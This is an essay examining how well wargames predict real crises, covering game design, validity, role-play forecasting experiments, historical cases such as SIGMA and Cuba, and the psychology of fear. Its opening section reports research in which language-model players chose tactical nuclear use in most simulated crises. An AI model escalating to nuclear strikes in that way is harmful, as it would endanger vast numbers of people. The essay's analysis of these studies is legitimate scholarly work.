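# How far wargames can predict real crises: fear, domestic politics, allies, law and the reading of AI results

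## What is a wargame, and what would it mean for one to predict a crisis?

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences within the game. In PolicyEd's short lecture *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford says that Prussian officers trained on a board game of this kind, and that the US Navy's games between the world wars helped it to win in the Pacific. A political-military game is a wargame that focuses on leaders' choices in a crisis more than on the movement of forces. It was developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on nuclear strategy. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of that work, describes how RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built a version because they disagreed about how to bring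 politics, psychology and culture into military gaming.

In some recent games, language models play the leaders and no people take part. These models are AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reported that three such models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of 21 simulated crises, and the press ran headlines like Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Critics answer that nobody in such a game is afraid, faces voters, has allies to keep or must satisfy a lawyer. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that people play with survival in mind, while a model has neither that concern nor a grudge against the person running the game.

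Much of this answer also applies to games with human players. Officials playing a wargame are not in danger either, yet governments have drawn lessons from such games for decades. So the answer either discredits wargaming as a whole or depends on details that the short version leaves out.

### From scenario to debrief

Most of the work on a wargame comes before anyone plays. A UK government booklet on wargaming describes a process that starts with a commission, which fixes the aim. Next come the scenario, the roles, the rules and a plan for recording data, followed by playtests of growing complexity. The scenario includes a "road to war", an invented history that explains why the two sides are close to war.

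On the day, each team reads its briefing, argues over what to do and submits its orders. A group of non-players, the white cell, collects the orders and decides what they lead to, a step called adjudication. If both sides have launched an offensive, for example, the white cell may use a model, a rulebook or its own judgement to settle who lost what. It then writes up the new situation and adds news to keep up the pressure, and the next move begins. After the last move, the players explain their thinking in a debrief. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, treat the debrief as essential because a list of moves gives little indication of why players made them.

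Adjudicators have considerable power over a wargame's result. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, notes that they often work in haste and out of sight, and sometimes push the game in the direction they want. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, warn that a white cell could, at worst, steer play toward an outcome that suits the sponsor's favourite programme.

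The moves in a nuclear crisis game usually come from an escalation ladder, a list of actions ordered from protest to all-out nuclear war. The strategist Herman Kahn drew up the best-known ladder in 1965, with 44 rungs, and Payne adapted it into 30 options. An important threshold on the ladder separates tactical nuclear use, against forces in the theatre of war, from strategic use, a large-scale attack on the enemy's homeland. A lower threshold separates conventional fighting from any nuclear use, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald and others argue that a moral norm, the nuclear taboo, discourages leaders from crossing it. The taboo differs from deterrence, in which a leader holds back for fear of retaliation, because it may restrain a leader even when the enemy has no means of striking back. A record of moves can show that a leader held back, but not which of the two was the reason.

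Whether a contest between language models counts as a wargame is disputed. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) lists four defining features: human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. US joint doctrine, as quoted by Appleget, Kline and Burks, also requires that "people make decisions". Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat all-model games as wargaming, because in their view such games yield data about language models and none about human judgement. That claim matters more than the name. Here, "AI wargame" means a game in which models take the players' roles, and "human wargame" means the older kind, played by people.

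Unlike human players, AI players have also been trained by a developer in ways that may affect how they play. After a model has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the training rewards it for giving the kind they rate highly. Payne suspects that RLHF explains why GPT-5.2, one of his three models, held back in games without a deadline, though he concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

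### Teaching, exploratory and analytic games

Goldblum and Reddie sort wargames by use. A teaching game is meant to improve its players, so its designer may legitimately rig it. An instructor who wants officers to worry about conventional fighting turning nuclear can make that happen in the game, and the frequency of nuclear use then reflects what the instructor wanted to teach.

Exploratory games bring experts or officials together to find out which information they ask for, which weapons turn out to matter, and which options nobody had thought of. The US game Proud Prophet, played in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) says the game contributed to a turn in US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Because such a game typically runs only once, it shows, in Goldblum and Reddie's phrase, "a"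 potential future, but not whether that future was likely.

An analytic game is built like an experiment. To learn whether hypersonic missiles make nuclear war more likely, a designer writes one scenario, randomly assigns players to groups, gives the missiles to only some groups, and runs each version many times. Goldblum, Reddie and colleagues did something similar with SIGNAL, a game in which cards represent military capabilities, so the designers can add or remove one weapon without changing the rest. They found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely and substitute for larger ones.

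Few games reach this standard. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed lacked adequate control runs or a proper account of statistical significance, which they blame largely on cost. Computer players are appealing in large part because they reduce that cost. But Payne acknowledges that his 21 games are too few for firm statistical confidence in every finding.

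### Four things that a game might predict

People who run wargames tend to deny that the games predict anything. A speaker for IDA, the US Institute for Defense Analyses, says wargaming "is not meant to be a predictive tool", and the *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French joint doctrine centre, contains much the same disclaimer. PolicyEd's lecture says that games can show how and why an outcome came about, but not what will happen. Tecott argues that this is too modest, because a game that identifies the causes of a behaviour should improve forecasts of that behaviour, at least as probabilities. She seems right, and the disagreement shrinks once "predict" is split into four claims.

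The boldest claim predicts a single event, such as that a particular government will back down in a particular crisis. Because the outcome may depend on one leader's temper, a garbled message or luck, this claim requires the closest match to reality, which no wargame can provide.

A weaker claim is about a rate, for example that one in ten crises of a certain type ends in nuclear use. Luck averages out over many runs, but to support it the games must include everything that raises or lowers the rate, at about its real strength, and the scenarios must be a fair sample of real crises. Anyone who reads "95% of games" as a forecast for the world is making this kind of claim.

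Often the useful claim is about direction: a deadline, say, or a new weapon makes nuclear use more likely. Here a game can be badly wrong about the rate and still be right. Write *r*₀ for the real rate without the new condition and *r*₁ for the real rate with it, and let the game add errors *b*₀ and *b*₁. The effect that the game shows is

(*r*₁ + *b*₁) − (*r*₀ + *b*₀) = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) + (*b*₁ − *b*₀).

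If the two errors are equal, they cancel. Suppose the real rates are 10% without the new weapon and 25% with it, and the lack of fear adds 40 points to both. The game then shows 50% and 65%, which are far too high as forecasts, but the 15-point difference is correct. Now suppose that fear restrains leaders less when the weapon is present, perhaps because frightened leaders are then tempted to strike first. Leaving fear out might then add 40 points without the weapon and only 20 with it. The game would show 50% and 45%, wrongly suggesting that the weapon lowers the rate. So a game that leaves something out can still get the direction of an effect right if the omission changes both versions about equally, but may get it wrong otherwise. Very high rates also make increases hard to detect, because a game that already ends in nuclear use 95% of the time can show a rise of at most 5 points.

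League and Dawson give an informal example with AI players. Two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, and they avoided it again after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear use followed. The designers ran each version only a few times, and they say the result is only a lead to follow up. It suggests which changes make nuclear use more likely, and that does not depend on 95%, or any other figure, being the rate in real crises.

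The fourth claim is about how leaders will reason: which considerations they will weigh, which intelligence they will discount, and how a group will talk itself into or out of a strike. Panda and Reddie see much of a wargame's value in what it shows about this reasoning. Such a claim can be right even if the game ends differently from the real crisis. But the players need to know roughly what leaders know, and omissions in the game can still distort the reasoning, because players won't raise a worry that the game gives them no reason to have.

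### Kinds of validity

One way a wargame can fall short is by lacking *internal validity*, the degree to which a difference in results comes from what the designer changed. If the teams with hypersonic missiles also happened to have the more aggressive officers, the comparison would have little internal validity. Random assignment is the standard remedy.

*External validity* is how far a finding holds outside the game. Hypersonic missiles might affect the choices of students playing a Baltic scenario but not those of ministers, or of anyone in a crisis over Taiwan.

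*Ecological validity* is how closely behaviour in a test matches behaviour in the real world. Former officials who argue in a room and then see the enemy's reply are closer to a real cabinet than a person ticking a box in a survey, and Lin-Greenberg and colleagues regard this as the chief merit of wargames. Tecott agrees that wargames are more realistic than surveys but doubts that this is enough to make them a good guide to real crises. When a game's stakes represent destroyed cities and millions of dead, she writes, it is "still a leap" to suppose that players think as policymakers would under that stress.

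### The shortage of real cases

It is hard to test whether wargames predict nuclear crises because there are almost no real ones to compare them with. Panda and Reddie note that there are no nuclear wars between states to observe. Payne notes that in some 80 years, no one has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers.

The absence of nuclear use in crises since 1945 is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty of those crises were serious enough to count and that each carried an independent 14% chance of nuclear use. The chance of getting through all twenty without a detonation would still be about 5%, so the record is compatible with a negligible risk and, just barely, with a risk of one in seven per crisis. It does rule out very high rates. If the true rate were 95%, even two crises in a row without nuclear use would be a 1-in-400 event. But this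 counts against the AI result only if the historical crises were as severe as the simulated ones, and Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) pointed out that Payne's regimes often faced a first strike or annihilation. Payne himself raises the possibility of survivorship bias, in which the taboo looks robust only because no crisis has yet been severe enough to break it.

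### The critique as an argument

With so few outcomes to check, the case against wargames has to go through the conditions of play. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Leaders in a real crisis act under certain pressures, among them fear, domestic politics, the wishes of allies, and law.
2. Wargames omit these pressures, or include them only as words in a briefing.
3. These pressures change what people choose.
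4. Therefore the choices that players make in wargames do not transfer to real crises.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The second is truer of some games than others. A designer can seat an ally's team in the next room, but can't put the players' families within range of a missile. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which is empirical. We need experiments and historical evidence to learn whether fear alters a decision, by how much and in which direction, and the answer may differ from one pressure to the next.

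Until someone fills in those answers, the argument doesn't establish whether games overstate or understate escalation. Payne thinks intense fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, but a leader who fears losing his missiles to a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early. Voters may punish a president for starting a war or for backing down from a threat, and an ally may urge caution or firmness. Game design can also bias results in either direction. League and Dawson observe that games give players a strong bias toward action, which would inflate escalation. Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* criticizes many nuclear simulations because a white cell steers them away from escalation or they stop as soon as nuclear hostilities begin, either of which would hide escalation. A critic who holds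 that real leaders would use nuclear weapons less often than the players in some game therefore needs evidence that the pressures missing from the game would, taken together, restrain leaders.

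## How well have past games matched what real decision-makers later did?

Researchers can test games without measuring each missing pressure separately. They ask people to play out a real dispute whose outcome the players do not know, then compare the players' decision with the one the real parties reached. If play without real stakes were worthless as a guide, the players should do no better than guessing. Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green in New Zealand and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, ran a series of such experiments, which remain the most systematic evidence on the question.

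### Student role-plays of real disputes

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of forecasting how six real disputes ended. One was role-play, mostly by university students. Each player read a description of one character and then an account of the dispute, usually with the names changed. The players formed groups with one person in each role and negotiated, typically for up to an hour, until they agreed or ran out of time. They then matched their decision to an option on a short list. In the dispute over a steel company's investment in new technology, for example, the options were to buy zero, one or two new plants. A forecast counted as correct if it matched what the real parties had done.

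These role-plays are simpler than wargames, because no umpire works out the consequences of a move and tells the players. But as in a wargame, the players act out a conflict in which they have nothing to lose.

Other people read the same material and made a forecast without playing. Some, mostly students, simply gave their opinion, which Green calls unaided judgement. Others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Green wrote to 558 of them and received forecasts from 21. Averaged over the six disputes, the role-plays were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and unaided judgement 28%. Picking an option at random would have been right 27% of the time.

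The game theorists beat chance only because of one case, a conflict between the board of a drug company and the consumers of one of its drugs. Nobody played the consumers, and Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, dropped the case because he thinks role-play suits conflicts in which opposing parties interact. Without it, the game theorists scored 28%, level with chance, and the role-plays 61%. Dropping a case after seeing the results is usually bad practice, and this was the only case the game theorists had won. Still, the role-plays were well ahead even with it included.

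Critics also asked whether the choice of disputes favoured role-play. Researchers tend to pick cases that look interesting, and a case may look interesting because its outcome was surprising, which would make it harder to predict by judgement alone. Armstrong checked whether role-play's advantage came mainly from the hard cases. Compared with unaided judgement, role-play cut errors by about the same proportion in the three easiest disputes (48%) as in the three hardest (50%).

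Other commentators suggested that game theorists might do better on different kinds of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, took up the suggestion and added three disputes of types on which game theorists had themselves published forecasts. These were an employee's pay grievance, a telecoms takeover, and a confrontation in 1975 in which Iraq and Syria massed troops over the water of the Euphrates. The game theorists did improve, to 39% on the new disputes from 26% on the five earlier ones, but the role-plays scored 63%. The combined results, as percentages of correct forecasts, were:

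| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and the government over funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
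| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

In all eight disputes, role-play predicted the real decisions more accurately than the game theorists did. If the two methods were equally accurate, that would happen by chance about once in 256 times.

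Green concedes that eight disputes is a small sample and that he cannot show they represent conflicts in general. He also notes that the researchers drew up the list of options for six of them after the dispute was over, so knowing the outcome may have influenced the list. For the other two, the football and nurses' disputes, role-play predictions were right 60% and 82% of the time. That is no worse than for the rest, which is some evidence that hindsight in the lists doesn't explain the result.

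A bigger worry is that nearly all of this evidence comes from two collaborators who expected role-play to do best. Armstrong had already used four of the six original disputes in his own research. He also told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept his paper, and then published a favourable assessment of it there. He discusses demand effects, which are changes in behaviour caused by cues about what the experimenter expects. He thinks they were unlikely to matter, but invites someone more sympathetic to game theory to repeat the work.

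### Why role-play did better than expert opinion

*Role Thinking*, a later experiment, tested whether role-players do well because they see the dispute from another party's side. Participants considered how each party would view the situation, without acting it out. The 27 naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and the 103 second-year undergraduates 33%, against 28% for chance. Groups that acted out the same nine disputes were right 60% of the time.

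Expertise didn't help much either. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing. More experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones. In Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), experts who systematically compared the dispute with similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time, an improvement but still well short of the role-plays.

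The gain seems to come from interaction. An expert forecasting a strike has to guess how management will answer the union's offer, then how the union will respond, and an early wrong guess spoils the rest. In a role-play, someone actually makes the counter-offer. That is a reason to prefer games to expert opinion even when the players feel none of the real parties' pressures, because the expert doesn't feel them either.

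A single role-play was still wrong 38% of the time. Green did better by taking the most common decision across all the role-plays of a dispute, which was correct for seven of the eight disputes. This evens out accidents such as one unusually stubborn player, but it can't correct an error that most groups share. In the artists' dispute, only four of 14 groups chose the real outcome, in which the government gave in to the artists. A different option was more popular, and running more groups would probably have made that wrong answer look more certain. Constraints that a game omits may cause shared errors like this, since fear, for example, is missing from every run.

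The disputes were also very different from a nuclear crisis. Seven of the eight concerned employment, business or public funding, and the real parties were in no physical danger. Only the Euphrates case involved two governments close to war. Nine of its ten role-plays correctly ended with Syria releasing more water, but six of the eight game theorists also expected that, as did half the students who gave an opinion. Because the dispute ended peacefully, it doesn't show whether role-playing would correctly predict a war.

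### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

For crises between states, the record consists mostly of single cases. The most striking is a pair of political-military games, SIGMA I and SIGMA II, that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff sponsored in April and September 1964. American officials and officers played both sides of the Vietnam War to explore whether bombing the North would make the government in Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The teams playing Hanoi answered American pressure by sending more men south instead of giving in, and the American side was drawn toward a ground war. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes a role-play by senior US officers, apparently one of these games, in which not bombing did better than limited or full-scale bombing.

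The United States began Rolling Thunder, a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam, in March 1965 and continued it until late 1968. North Vietnam kept sending troops south, and by 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops in South Vietnam. The game had correctly predicted both Hanoi's response and the American escalation that followed.

However, only part of SIGMA's finding can be checked in this way. The real war supports the claim that bombing would fail, but it can't show whether not bombing would have gone better, because nobody tried that. Without the bombing, South Vietnam might have collapsed sooner.

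Knowledge at Wharton adds that the administration ignored the result. That is true of the policy, but the officials were less careless than it suggests. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, believed that heavy bombing would work where a gradual campaign would not. The game gave him little reason to change his mind, because Hanoi's refusal to yield was Americans' guess about how Hanoi would behave, and anyone who already disagreed with that guess could dismiss the result.

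McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, had taken part in the SIGMA II wargame. In February 1965 he recommended sustained bombing, putting its chance of success between 25% and 75%. He argued that even a failed campaign would be worthwhile because it would answer the charge, at home and abroad, that the United States hadn't done all it could. He could make this argument without rejecting the game's result, because the game tested whether bombing would change Hanoi's behaviour, while he was partly concerned with how the United States would look if it did nothing.

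### The missile crisis and the Pacific war

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, designed crisis games for US officials in the early 1960s. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in them, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, quotes the remark from the political scientist Reid Pauly's study of 26 Cold War games and considers it perhaps the best illustration of how realistic such games were.

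The remark has some value as evidence because McNaughton made it during the crisis, before he could know how it would end. But he was comparing what the two experiences were like, not checking a forecast. Schelling's games might have reproduced the arguments, the shortage of information and the time pressure without indicating whether Khrushchev would withdraw his missiles. McNaughton's respect for games also didn't lead him to oppose the bombing of North Vietnam. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, Schelling advised him on the Vietnam conflict, especially on Rolling Thunder.

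The most famous claim for wargaming concerns the US Naval War College. *Trends in Modern War Gaming* recounts that William McCarty Little joined the college's faculty in 1887 and developed two-sided games there. Between the world wars, students repeatedly played games against Japan, code-named Orange. Chester Nimitz, a former student who went on to command the Pacific Fleet, claimed long after the war with Japan that the college had played it so often, and in so many ways, that only the kamikaze attacks near the end came as a surprise.

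Taken literally, the claim is false. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet, and so did Japanese skill at fighting at night. At Savo Island in August 1942, a Japanese force sank three American cruisers and an Australian one in a single night battle. The claim also becomes less impressive as the number of games grows. If each game had only a 2% chance of resembling the war that came, the chance that at least one of 100 independent games would resemble it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, but a planner in 1935 would have had no way of knowing which one.

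Still, the games could help without predicting what would happen. By playing a Pacific campaign many times, officers saw the problems of distance, fuel and bases that any such war would involve, and learned that a quick dash across the ocean was likely to fail. Nimitz's claim is better evidence that the games prepared people to think about a war with Japan than that they predicted its course.

### Expectations before the invasion of Ukraine

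People sometimes cite Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as a failure of wargaming, because many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall quickly. The press reported that month that General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, had told members of Congress the city could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces gave up trying to take Kyiv and had left the area by early April.

The best-known wrong forecasts about the war in Ukraine were intelligence and military assessments, and the public record doesn't trace them to a wargame. The most prominent public games of a Russian attack, which RAND ran in 2014 and 2015, were about the Baltic states, not Ukraine. A group at the US Marine Corps University did play the invasion of Ukraine beforehand. In an account published about a week after the war began, the group said its game had anticipated much of the early fighting. That is encouraging,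 but a group whose game had wrongly ended with Russian troops in central Kyiv would have had much less reason to publish.

US intelligence correctly forecast Putin's decision to invade Ukraine but was wrong about how the fighting would go. The pessimistic assessments of Ukraine's chances gave much weight to Russia's advantage in troops and equipment, and too little to its poor planning and the Ukrainians' will to fight. Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in March 2022 that he had been wrong to doubt that will. A wargame built on the same assumptions would probably have produced the same error.

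### Why the remembered cases mislead

Somebody had a reason to tell the story of SIGMA, Nimitz's games and the Marine Corps game. Most games leave no public record, because governments keep them secret or nobody writes them up. If matches are publicised more often than misses, a poor method can look good. Suppose that 30 of 100 games match later events, and that people publicise 60% of the matches but only 10% of the misses. The public would hear of 18 matches and seven misses, so the method would appear to be right 72% of the time when it was actually right 30% of the time.

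Green and Armstrong's experiments have less of this problem. Green and Armstrong fixed the options before the role-play began and counted every group, including those that got the outcome wrong. This is the main reason to trust their 62% more than stories about admirals, even though the disputes they studied were much smaller.

Warnings are also hard to judge by what happened later. If a game predicts that a policy will end in disaster and the government drops the policy, the disaster doesn't happen and the game looks alarmist. A warning looks right only if the government goes ahead and disaster follows, so the famous warnings tend to be ones that people ignored. SIGMA is an example. Green gives another from New Zealand, where the electricity company Contact Energy had its executives role-play the firms in a new power market. Because the results contradicted their beliefs, the executives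 set them aside. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

If President Johnson had decided not to bomb because of SIGMA, and South Vietnam had then fallen in 1965, people might now blame the game for losing the war. The government did take the warning from the nuclear game Proud Prophet seriously, so nobody can check whether limited nuclear use would really have ended as it did in the game.

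A game can match the real outcome for the wrong reasons. Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* notes that agreement with real events gives a simplified model some overall support but does not confirm that each simplification was correct. A game that leaves out both the fear that restrains a leader and the voters who demand action might get one crisis right because the two omissions cancel out, then get the next one badly wrong.

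### Which predictions the record supports

Predictions about what particular people will decide in a particular dispute are the boldest kind, yet they have the best experimental support. Role-plays predicted decisions much better than the alternatives did when the choice was from a short list, especially when researchers pooled many runs. But the disputes were over pay, business and funding, except for one between two states near war, so the results don't justify confidence in a single run of a game about a nuclear crisis.

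There is almost no evidence on whether outcomes occur as often in real life as they do in games. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties in which role-plays gave a 42% chance that the contract would be cancelled, while unaided judgement gave 12%. The parties did cancel it. Both methods had made agreement the more likely result, but the role-plays gave much better warning of the danger. Still, one cancellation can't show whether the right figure was 42%, 60% or 90%. To test that, researchers would need many negotiations for which role-plays had given about a 42% chance of cancellation, and would then check whether about 42% of them ended that way. Nuclear crises are far too rare for such a test.

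There is slightly more evidence for claims about the direction of an effect. SIGMA correctly indicated that bombing would lead Hanoi to step up its effort, but calling this correct is partly a judgement, because there was no comparable war in which the United States held back. Green and Armstrong's experiments don't test such claims, because they compared ways of forecasting a dispute and didn't vary the dispute to see how behaviour would change.

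The evidence that games anticipate leaders' reasoning is plentiful but informal. McNaughton recognised the missile crisis from Schelling's games, and Nimitz's officers had worked through the difficulties of a Pacific war in games long before they fought one. Nobody measured either effect, and both accounts come from people who had taken part in the games and thought well of them. Still, the accounts make it plausible that games can reveal the problems and arguments leaders will face, even when they predict the wrong outcome.

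This record shows that choices made without real stakes can tell us something about choices made with them, contrary to the broadest form of the critique. Students with nothing to lose anticipated the decisions of people whose wages, companies and public funding were at stake, and did so better than specialists. But almost none of those people had reason to fear for their lives, so the experiments don't show how much fear would have changed their decisions.

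## How do fear and bodily danger change decisions, and what do players miss without them?

Fear can make a leader hold back or attack, and psychologists know a fair amount about how it does both. They know much less about how large either effect would be in a nuclear crisis, because researchers can't ethically put people in that much danger. Most measurements come from laboratory experiments in which people stood to lose a little money or expected a mild electric shock.

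### What fear does to judgement

A frightened person looks for signs of danger and thinks bad outcomes are more likely. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people estimated risks more pessimistically and preferred safer options, while angry people were more optimistic and took more risks. That autumn, soon after the attacks of 11 September, Lerner and other colleagues ran a similar test on 973 Americans. They asked some to focus on what frightened them about terrorism and others on what angered them. The frightened group expected more danger and planned more precautions. Because fear and anger have opposite effects on how much risk people accept, we can't tell whether real leaders would take more or less risk than players just from knowing that they feel more emotion.

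Stress also makes people consider fewer options. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students a series of decision problems on a computer and told some of them to expect electric shocks. Those students more often answered before they had looked at every option, and they went through the options in a haphazard order. Keinan set no time limit, so the threat alone made them hurry. A leader who believes missiles are in the air would also have a real deadline, and McDermott (2026) warns that newer weapons such as hypersonic missiles increase the time pressure.

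Lack of sleep makes it harder to change a plan. Yvonne Harrison and James Horne (1999) had ten volunteers play a realistic marketing game, once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. After 32 to 36 hours awake, the volunteers were repeating failed moves and struggling to take in new developments, and their play collapsed. They still did as well as usual on a test of critical reasoning about written material. A tired adviser might therefore write a clear memo while defending a plan that no longer fits the situation. A long crisis such as the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days, can deprive officials of sleep, but most wargame players sleep normally. A designer could reproduce this effect by keeping players up all night.

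People in a calm, "cold" state underestimate how much fear, anger or pain would change their choices, and people in a "hot" state have similar trouble imagining how they would choose when calm. The economist George Loewenstein called this the hot-cold empathy gap. In experiments on stage fright, Loewenstein, Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that people who only imagined being asked to perform in front of an audience thought they would be more willing to do it than people who really faced the performance were.

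Because of this gap, even an expert player who answers sincerely can be wrong about what they would do in a real crisis. A former minister who says in the debrief that she would have ordered the strike is predicting how she would act in an emotional state she isn't in. The stage-fright result suggests that people overestimate their courage when they make such predictions, so players may accept risks that would frighten them in reality. But calm people also underestimate anger, so a player who expects to accept the loss of a city for the sake of peace may be just as mistaken.

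### Why nuclear threats depend on emotion

Thomas Schelling compared two nuclear powers to climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But either can move closer to the edge, where the ground might give way. The one who can bear less of this risk will concede. Schelling called such a move a "threat that leaves something to chance", and the contest is known as brinkmanship.

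Pauly and McDermott find a gap in this account in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). If a plane strays over the border or a missile goes off by mistake, a leader must still decide whether to answer with nuclear weapons. A fully rational leader who expected annihilation in return would always decline. If everyone knew that, nobody would fear such an accident, and the threat would have no force. Pauly and McDermott conclude that much of the risk comes from the leaders, who may choose war out of panic or rage, or because they misread a false alarm.

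They describe three ways this can happen. A leader may overreact to an accident. A leader may lose self-control when humiliated or provoked. Or someone else may escalate, such as a local commander with authority to fire, or an enemy whose red line the leader unknowingly crossed. In each case somebody still makes a choice, but the other side can't be sure what it will be, and that uncertainty gives the threat its force.

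Pauly and McDermott worry most about the desire for revenge, which makes retaliation believable even when it would achieve nothing. Negotiators have sometimes used this effect. During the Middle East war of 1973, the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that leaders in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". Faked emotion works less well. Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything when angry, even use nuclear weapons. A senior North Vietnamese diplomat later explained that Hanoi had watched American troops leave step by step and concluded that Nixon had less and less force to back his threats.

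Wargame players are in something like Hanoi's position, because they know that the people in the next room are calm, or at worst annoyed. Players are unlikely to launch in a panic, which removes one cause of escalation, but they also don't have to fear that the other side will, which removes a reason to back down. The game will be more peaceful than a real crisis if the first effect is larger, and more violent if the second is. Pauly and McDermott's work can't settle which effect is larger, because it offers a theory illustrated with historical cases and no new measurements.

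### Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of fear as a restraint. On 16 October 1962 John F. Kennedy expected to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Within days he had settled on a naval quarantine, which left Nikita Khrushchev time to reconsider. On 27 October Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the island without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb an anti-aircraft site if that happened, but he held off. Khrushchev had written to him the day before that they should stop pulling on the ends of a rope in which they had tied the knot of war. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled wondering on the evening of the 27th whether he would live to see another Saturday.

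The leaders and advisers in the Cuban missile crisis were plainly frightened, but that doesn't prove fear changed their decisions. The US Air Force couldn't promise to destroy all the missiles, and a single surviving missile might have destroyed an American city. A calm person with the same information could well have preferred the quarantine to an air strike. The crisis also ended in a bargain, part of it secret, so each leader had something to gain by stopping.

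Fidel Castro was frightened too, but he drew the opposite conclusion. On the night of 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He urged the Soviet Union never to let the Americans use nuclear weapons first if they invaded Cuba. Khrushchev understood this as a proposal to start a nuclear war and was appalled.

The men in the most immediate bodily danger may have been the crew of B-59, a Soviet submarine that US destroyers were trying to force to the surface with small explosive charges. The crew were exhausted, the heat was extreme and they had no contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, before other officers calmed him down. Other Soviet submariners have disputed his account. Danger made Kennedy more careful, but if Orlov's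 account is accurate, it pushed the captain towards using a nuclear weapon.

### When fear favours striking first

A simple calculation shows how the same emotion can lead in both directions. Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability *q* that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack. Waiting will cost *L* lives if the attack comes and none if it doesn't. Striking first will destroy some of the enemy's weapons, but the rest will still kill *S* people at home. If the leader cares only about deaths at home, striking first looks better when

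*qL* > *S*, or *q* > *S*/*L*.

Suppose 100 million people could die if a leader waits, and a first strike would reduce the deaths to 40 million. Striking first then looks better once the leader thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. A leader who puts the chance at 20% when calm would wait, but would launch if fear raised that estimate to 50%. If the enemy kept most of its missiles in submarines, 95 million people would die even after a first strike. The leader would then have to be more than 95% sure of an attack for striking first to look better, so fear would be much less likely to change the decision.

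Lerner and Keltner's fearful subjects had a safe option and chose it. Kennedy had one too, because he could accept a quarantine and negotiate. A leader who believes that an attack is coming and that the country's missiles won't survive it has no safe option, so a general preference for safety doesn't predict what that leader will do. Pauly and McDermott add that warning systems make this worse when governments set them to avoid missing a real attack, because they then produce more false alarms. In 1962 the United States hastily pointed early-warning radars south towards Cuba, and these were prone to false alarms.

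Leckband, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, compares the Cuban missile crisis with the more recent crisis over North Korea's missiles. He associates fear with restraint in the first case and with serious consideration of a US attack in the second, where American leaders saw high stakes and doubted their ability to cope with the danger. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of fear from other differences between the crises. For example, North Korea's arsenal was far smaller than the Soviet one, so a first strike against it would have looked less suicidal even to a calm president.

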